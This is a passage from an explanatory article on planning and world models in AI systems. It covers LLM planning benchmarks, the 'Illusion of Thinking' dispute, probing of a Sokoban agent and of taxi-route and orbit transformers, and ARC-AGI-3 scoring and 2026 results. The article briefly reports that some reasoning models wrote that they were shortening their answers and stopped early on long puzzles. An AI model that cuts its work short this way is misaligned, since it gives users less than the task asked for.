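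GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It averaged 0.67 after changes in the rewards and 0.60 after changes in the doors. The story significantly affected the models' scores, but the shape of the graph had a larger effect. Graphs with dense clusters, like the community graphs in Mark and colleagues' experiment, were especially hard. GPT-4 could list which places were connected, but it invented links, took needlessly long routes or went in circles. When asked for the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed all 30 attempts at its least random setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the other settings.

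Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the models did better on small graphs because the prompt already described whole routes, so the models only had to recall a route and change one step. Telling the models to search the graph systematically helped with some tasks, but not consistently.

These results are for models from 2023. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models two facts, such as "Alice's daughter is Beth" and "Beth's daughter is Carol", and asked about a relationship that followed from them. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. But each problem involved only three people or things, so it was much easier than finding a route through 15 rooms.

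### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

PlanBench's first results came from models without training in written reasoning. In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models also had a basic limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, changed the size of a problem instead of its names. They used four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
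- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is a version of the block-stacking problem.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On small puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help.

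*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, made three main objections.

The clearest objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Nobody can get six or more pairs across in a boat that holds three, yet the models got a zero for failing. This is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. They pointed out, however, that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases and found that the tightness of the constraints mattered more than the size of the puzzle. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

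Lawsen also argued that the longest answers exceeded the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000. This is a valid objection to the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks. But the limit cannot explain failures with eight disks, where a full answer takes only about 2,550 tokens and the first mistake typically came around move 40. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models chose to stop early. Some did write that they were shortening the answer, but stopping early does not explain illegal moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks.

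The third objection was that the models could give a correct method even when they could not write out every move. Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs were probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. The programs show that the models could produce the right procedure, but not that they could follow it for hundreds of moves or devise one for an unfamiliar puzzle.

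A model's accuracy can collapse sharply without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.73% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It will solve 71% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven disks, 50% with eight, 25% with nine and only 6% with ten, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that accuracy on this puzzle fell as the number of moves grew, much as it would if small errors were adding up. It also shuffled the disks' labels to prevent models from reciting a memorized solution. Shojaee and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when made to always choose its most probable next token. Random choice of tokens is therefore an unlikely cause, but a model can make occasional mistakes without any randomness.

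Accumulating errors do not explain the River Crossing failures well, because those failures often came after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of that puzzle. The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests: the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures and at some short puzzles with tight constraints.

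Newer models still have this problem to some extent. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles and again reported that performance collapsed sharply as the puzzles grew. According to *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), letting leading models write and run code substantially reduced such failures.

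### How newer models do

The early PlanBench scores are now badly out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems of eight kinds for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a paper since updated with models from 2026. The new Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. In a renamed version of the problems, random strings replaced all the names.

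| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The best model tested solved more problems than the planning program in ordinary wording and nearly as many after renaming. GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps, so reasoning models are not generally limited to a few hundred steps. Renaming still affects performance, but much less for the strongest models than for GPT-4.

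Results on PlanBench itself are less consistent. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without tools, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3%. Renaming is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-5.4's low score, since the model also solved only 21.3% of a set of problems with ordinary names. The researchers had another language model compare each answer with a reference plan, so some valid alternatives may have been marked wrong. With an external planning program, GPT-5.4 solved all the Mystery Blocksworld problems.

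### Valid plans and efficient plans

A valid plan can be wasteful. On the four-block problem above, GPT-4 took both towers apart before putting orange on red. Its plan worked but took six steps instead of four.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured this kind of waste in Gemini 3 Pro. In their main problems, the model has to build one tower from blocks that start in separate stacks. The fewest possible steps are

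2 × (number of blocks lying on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

because moving any block takes two steps, and the bottom goal block can stay where it is. The four-block problem has two goal blocks, orange and red, with one block on top of orange. The formula gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4.

The researchers also disguised the problems as abstract graphs, without mentioning blocks or towers. The table became the center of a star and each stack became a path leading out from it, as in the graphs on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks had failed. Gemini 3 Pro, which could reason in writing before answering, found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. In the graph version, it failed occasionally from around 90 goal blocks and consistently above 150.

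Bohnet and colleagues write that the model's successful plans stayed at the minimum length, but this does not fit their reported results. The model solved about 58% of these problems but only 21% in the fewest possible steps. When each stack contained two goal blocks, which meant that clearing the stacks independently was no longer best, the model solved about as many problems but only 10% optimally. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

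When the wording changes, a model may need much more computation to find a plan even if its score drops only slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for Corrêa and colleagues' renamed problems than for the originals, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. The planning programs typically needed only seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Shojaee and colleagues found that, on easy puzzles, reasoning models often reached the right answer early and then kept exploring wrong ones.

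### What renaming can show about abstract structure

A model that does equally well after renaming does not depend on the original words. Renaming resembles the test that Mark and colleagues gave people, who used a familiar kind of graph with new pictures. But it leaves the rest of the problem intact, so a model may still recognize the problem. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of Corrêa and colleagues' eight kinds of problem, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game *Sokoban*, even though every name was a random string. It could then use strategies it had seen in training.

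Recognition does not explain all of the model's success. Renaming reduced the number of problems it solved by seven among the four kinds it never identified, and by a net seven among the four it did. Recognizing *Sokoban* from its rules alone also uses abstract structure, since the model has matched a new description to a pattern it already knows. But this doesn't show that the model could handle a pattern it has never seen. To test that, researchers would have to change the rules as well as the names, for instance by letting the hand carry two blocks.

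The prompt states the rules, as it does with Zimmerman and colleagues' invented languages, so these tests don't measure how well a model discovers rules. To discover the rules of Mystery Blocksworld, an agent would need to try attacking different objects, notice when nothing happened and work out which condition was missing (province, planet or harmony).

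## Evidence from inside trained networks

Solving a puzzle or a renamed planning problem doesn't show whether an agent plans. The agent might predict where a series of moves leads, or it might have learned a huge number of reactions such as "box on the left, wall ahead, so go round". Both kinds of agent could make the same moves on familiar puzzles. To tell them apart, researchers examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output.

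### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small program that reads information from a network's activations. Researchers record the activations in many situations, label each situation with a fact such as "this box will later move right", and fit the probe to predict the label from the activations. The decoder that read distances to the goal from Ritter and colleagues' network was a probe.

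Most probes compute weighted sums of a network's activations. Suppose the network has two activations for a square, with values (1, 0), and the probe's weights are (2, 0) for "right" and (0, 2) for "never moves". The score for "right" is 1×2 + 0×0 = 2, and the score for "never moves" is 1×0 + 0×2 = 0, so the probe outputs "right".

A probe that is powerful enough may succeed by computing the answer itself from raw information that the network only passes along. Researchers check for this by fitting the same kind of probe to the network's input, or to random labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) adds that even a sound probe does not show that the network relies on the information when it makes a prediction.

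Interventions test whether the activations a probe reads also affect the agent's behavior. In the example, adding the "never" weights to the activations changes them to (1, 2), and the probe's output switches to "never" by a score of 4 to 2. If the agent then leaves the box alone, the activations affected its behavior as the probe's output predicted. Random changes of the same size serve as a control, because any large enough disturbance might alter what an agent does.

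### Signs of planning in Sokoban

Much of this research uses *Sokoban*, in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a simulator or a search procedure. The network has a memory for each square of the board and updates all of them with the same small filters. Before each move, it runs its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

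After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. A network designed to carry out value iteration solved 56%, and one that used a learned simulator solved 84%. Guez and colleagues also looked for behavior they would expect from a planner. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, performance fell by only 3.5%. When they made the agent stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An agent that had only fixed reactions should not benefit from waiting, because the board looks the same afterward.

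These signs are suggestive, but Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behavior and left the mechanism open.

### The plan inside the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two facts about each square:

- from which direction the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does; and
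- in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The probe for a square received only the 32 activations that the network stores for that square, yet it predicted both facts far better than a probe given the same square of the actual board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

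The paths took shape over several ticks. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often at the same time. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then shifted to a longer one that worked. Waiting helped because five steps of standing still gave the network 15 more ticks, during which the decoded plan came to match the agent's later moves more closely.

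Bush and colleagues also built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and the weights for a direction to the start of the long route. When they made these changes in the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random changes. It pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of levels, compared with 4.1% for random changes. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from waiting.

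These levels were simple and handmade. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used standard difficult levels. Its probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when success in any of the alternative directions counted, because the changes often failed when the new push would get a box stuck.

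Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. It had apparently learned to do this to gain time to plan. The decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

### Is it really planning?

Taufeeque and colleagues defined "search" as generating several plans, estimating the value of each and picking the best. They found no sign of such value estimates and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. Bush and colleagues required only that the agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences and act on them. They took the agent's switch away from blocked routes as a sign of evaluation.

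Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that 59 of the network's 96 memory channels, each a map of the whole board, store parts of the plan. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

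The network's filters extend the paths. One filter takes a "right" mark on one square and places another on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Walls produce negative values, which the filters carry back along a path to erase its last few steps so another route can take over. When two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

The filters therefore encode part of the game's transition rule, T, and the network uses it to work out moves it has not yet made. This counts as planning in the sense of choosing actions by predicting the results of new sequences, and it shows that model-free training can produce a planner in at least one agent. However, the network does not seem to compare complete plans by their expected reward, as a textbook search program would.

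But the rules of *Sokoban* never change. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned them over 250 million steps. They tested it with extra boxes and with walls that appeared or vanished, but not in a game where the player can pull boxes. A network with "pushing moves the box one square" fixed in its filters would presumably need more training to handle pulling.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

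Other experiments suggest that networks can perform well with a poor model of their world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions such as "north" or "southeast". The networks never saw a map and learned only to predict the next direction.

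One network was trained on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. All three did well on the usual tests. Their next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking one turn at a time is too easy a test. They imagine a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Its failure to track the board shows up only once a column is full.

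They therefore used two measures to compare longer continuations. For *compression*, they took two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations for both, and the score is roughly the share of pairs that pass. For *distinction*, they took two different situations and found continuations that are legal in one but not the other. The score, called recall, is the share of these differences that the network reproduces.

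They also replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | With 1% of turns replaced | With 10% replaced | With 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
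| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Finally, the researchers drew the street map that best fitted the routes each network produced. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional slips could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

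### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later overturned part of this conclusion for the random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the network's activations instead of drawing a map from its routes, and could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Given an intersection and a legal move, a probe identified the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time.

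The network also used this map. In one test, the researchers changed the activations to represent the taxi at a different corner, one move from its destination. The network then chose the right move from the new corner in 93% of cases, compared with 8% after random changes. The researchers also found a "compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

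Beckmann and colleagues found that the routes implied such a strange map because the network sometimes loses track of its location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and the pattern for the current one can become too weak to stand out. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at some other intersection. This happens mostly on long trips when the destination is still far away, a situation that was very rare in training.

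The compression score also depended on this. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, the activations still showed the correct shared corner for both routes. Moving the destination farther away lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167 without changing the routes already traveled. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691 and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The improvement supports their explanation, though many failures remained.

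The original conclusion is better supported for the other two networks. The one trained on shortest routes represented direction but little of the street layout. Only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard of accuracy, and a probe identified the correct next intersection 23.5% of the time.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planets also learns why they move as they do. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

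F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits.

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then tested it with a method they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method retrains the network itself on small sets of examples whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, then tests what it learned. A network that represents that state should give the same answer for two inputs that share a state, and usually different answers for inputs in different states.

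The orbit network did badly on this test, often treating very different states alike. When the researchers retrained it to predict the force, they looked for the formula that best described its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they did the same with a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

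Results for the board game *Othello* were more mixed. A transformer trained on game records made legal moves 99.9% of the time, but in the retraining test it tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network retained just enough of the board to find legal moves. But its original training clearly helped it learn a new task, identifying which color had more pieces. It reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for a network that started from scratch, so it had partial knowledge of the board.

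In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the missing force law to the design of the orbit experiment. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from data which symbols stood for nearby positions. It learned this only roughly, and calculating a force requires accurate distances.

Liu and colleagues gave their own network ordinary numbers and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions it could see. Newton's law needs only two, because for a short time step Δt

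next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. With two positions, a probe could read the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). With 100 positions, the force was less clear (about 0.9), but the dimensions of the ellipse were almost perfectly readable (about 0.998). The network had become Kepler instead of Newton.

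The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, since fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor learning the force. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. They also used only probes, so they did not show that either network relied on the quantity the probes could read.

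### What reconciles the results

Much of the difference comes from the kind of routes in the training data. Random walks include many wrong turns and what follows them, which shortest routes never do. The random-walk network also had more training data, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The network trained on altered street lengths was the same size as the shortest-route network and had ten times as many routes, yet it did no better. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports a related effect of variety in training. Networks that each learned a single task about the locations of cities formed different internal maps, and training on several tasks made the maps more alike.

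The training objective matters too. A network that predicts the next turn can do well by learning which turns are legal, but a *Sokoban* agent that learns only which pushes are legal will soon get a box stuck. Beckmann and colleagues tried an objective that also rewards a taxi network for predicting its own next internal state. The network's internal map improved, with the share of next intersections that a probe could identify rising from 81.9% to 94.8%, but its success with detours barely changed, from 77.5% to 78.5%.

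The studies also used different standards. The *Sokoban* researchers tested whether the agent forms and follows a plan for the level it is playing. The orbit study tested whether the network's knowledge carries over to a question it has never had to answer. An agent can pass the first test and fail the second, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't rule this out because it covers only a fixed environment.

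### Inside language models

Results from large language models are easier to misinterpret. Studies have found that probes can predict a city's location from a model's activations, which some researchers took as a sign of an internal map. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) points out that the names of neighboring cities appear in similar texts. A model that had learned only which words go together would give those names similar activations, so a probe could predict the cities' locations even if the model had no map. Botos and colleagues' brain comparison has a similar limit.

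Language models seem to find using a structure harder than representing it. In one kind of experiment, researchers assign the names of fruits to the points of a hidden graph and show the model a random walk, such as "apple, plum, fig". Mark and colleagues did something similar with people, using pictures. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that the activations of open-weights models can come to reflect the structure even when the models struggle to use it in a new task. The title of a later study, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), suggests that showing models a few worked examples gets them to use the structure. If so, some of these failures occur because the model doesn't apply a structure it has learned.

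Other studies look for plans that a model forms without writing them down. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is…", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on such sentences, and only those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded. When the models completed rhyming couplets, their activations encoded the rhyme and the approaching end of the line. But even the large models did not work backward from the rhyme to choose the earlier words.

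Researchers had reported stronger evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) notes that the site of the plan in that model appeared to move to the line break, before the new line began. It also stresses the difference between activations that a probe can use to predict a future word and activations that influence the word the model writes.

Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is a much smaller task than solving a *Sokoban* level, and these experiments don't cover the reasoning that newer models write before they answer. A reasoning model can write down its plan and read it back, so a weak plan in its activations doesn't necessarily limit what it can do. Researchers would have to intervene on both the written plan and the activations to find out which determines the model's next action.

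## Public tests in games with unstated rules

Outside researchers can't examine the activations of the leading closed models, so they have to judge these models by their behavior. Public benchmarks let them test every model on the same games and score the results in the same way. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the best-known benchmark of this kind, *ARC-AGI-3*, in March 2026. The renamed planning problems came with a full list of rules, but in these games the model is told neither the rules nor the goal.

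### How the games work

The benchmark has 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The controls vary by game and can include five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require players to combine what they have learned with new mechanics.

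The designers relied only on Core Knowledge, so they left out letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games were different enough from each other. If one program could solve two games and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar.

In the public game cd82, the screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a pattern. A player might solve a level as follows:

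1. Try action 3 and see the container rotate.
2. Try action 5 and see paint appear.
3. Rotate the container, use the paint again, and notice that a different side changes color.
4. Guess that the goal is to reproduce the pattern in the corner.
5. Work out which way to turn the container before each use of the paint, and carry out the plan.

Nobody tells the player that the pattern is a target, so step 4 is as necessary as the others. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 solved all six levels, and the other three never got past the second.

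A later level can change what a player needs to know. In the game ar25, movements on the first level are mirrored across a line, and on the second level the player can also move the line.

### How the scoring works

The benchmark's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and an agent needs a actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

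The paper's formula caps the level score before squaring it, which would allow a score of 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%. Squaring means that an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% instead of 50%.

Later levels have more weight. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose an agent completes four levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck:

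| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 50 | 36% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the agent scores 5.14 ÷ 21 = 24.5% for the game, although it completed two-thirds of the levels. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Here that limit is 10 ÷ 21 = 47.6%, even for an agent that beats the human baseline on all four levels it completes. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

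To limit costs, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. A model therefore scores at least (1 ÷ 5)² = 4% on any level it completes.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

The Foundation recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing center in San Francisco, without mentioning that the study was about AI. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, participants received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. They each tried about nine games, with one attempt per game. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The technical paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, while ARC Prize reports 458 participants.

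About ten people tried each game. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and revised or dropped games that fell short. "Humans solve 100%" therefore means that at least two people solved each game, even if the other eight or so failed.

The typical player did not solve most of the 25 public games. Players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and only six games were solved by more than half of the people who tried them. All ten players solved r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35. The 110 private games are harder by design, so a typical person would presumably solve a smaller share of them.

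People might have solved more games if they had kept trying. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, and the $5 reward was small compared with the fee participants received anyway.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. When there are two middle values, the Foundation uses the higher one, so if four people needed 20, 24, 30 and 50 actions, the baseline is 30. People who got stuck don't affect the baseline, so it describes successful players rather than typical ones, and on the last levels it reflects only the players who got that far.

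For example, ten people tried the seven-level game ka59. Three finished it, one completed six levels, one completed five, two completed only the first, and three completed none. A score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so these ten people averaged at most 44%, however efficiently they played. A model that scores 60% on the benchmark could be doing better than the average tester. To score 100%, it has to do about as well on every level as the median person who completed that level.

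### Below 1% in early 2026

When the benchmark came out, the best models scored close to zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores are for the 55 "semi-private" games, which the Foundation does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers when it tests their models. It reserves another 55 private games for its annual competition.

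Assuming six levels per game, a model would score about 0.5% if all it did was complete the tutorial level, at human efficiency, in six of the 55 games. The models therefore hardly ever got past the beginning, so wasting moves in games they understood was not the only reason for their low scores.

To find out why, the Foundation studied 160 replays of two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each public game, and a person checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common errors.

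The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out its purpose. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that action 3 rotated the container, and by its sixth that action 5 applied paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container before applying paint to reproduce the pattern, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as *Breakout*, in which a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. It then used its actions to test things that made sense only in *Breakout*. People can make this kind of mistake too, as Dubey and colleagues' players did with the princess.

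The third error was to win a level under a false assumption about the rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, wrongly assuming that a click teleported the character it controlled. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game. The first level of a seven-level game has a weight of 1 in 28, so this corresponds to a level score of about 57% and a human baseline of about 28 actions. By the benchmark's measure, the model had played the first level fairly efficiently despite misunderstanding it.

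Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and keep it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but often failed to act on the right one. In ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, then went on to consider *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and Tower of Hanoi. This comparison is less certain than the individual examples because GPT-5.5's replays came from a special mode designed to make it explain itself, not from the runs that produced its score.

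Forgetting may have contributed to these errors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. If the same happened to earlier models, a model that worked out a rule but left it out of its reply would have had to work it out again. A replay in which a model abandons a correct idea doesn't show whether the model rejected the idea or lost it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game when it could retain its reasoning, although no frontier model had passed that game's first level in the official setup.

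### From 0.5% to 81%

Scores rose quickly in the second half of the year. The table lists the highest scores on the semi-private games under the Foundation's standard setup, in which every model gets the same simple interface and no tools.

| Time in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Around the start of June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
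| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarize the March and early July figures as 0.51% and 7.78% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The Foundation had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort, so 30.2% may not be the best score it can get.

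The December figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the Foundation released on December 4. The report lists GPT-6.2 Astra second at 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. It also lists scores of 100% and 97.5% for those two models when they could retain their reasoning, and these match the Foundation's own table, ARC Prize's *Results*.

One model's score can vary as much between reasoning settings as scores vary between successive models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning turned off, so more reasoning did not always help. The best run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. Paying the human testers cost about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

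Many other models still do poorly at these games. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scores 81.7% on the earlier benchmark ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. In ARC-AGI-2, a few worked examples show how to transform one grid into another, and the model has to find the rule and apply it. These models are therefore good at finding abstract rules from evidence they are given, but do much worse when they have to collect the evidence themselves, guess the goal and keep track of a long series of moves.

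### Did the test stay the same?

The games in the semi-private set were meant to be a fixed standard, but the Foundation changed the scoring, instructions and spending limits during 2026.

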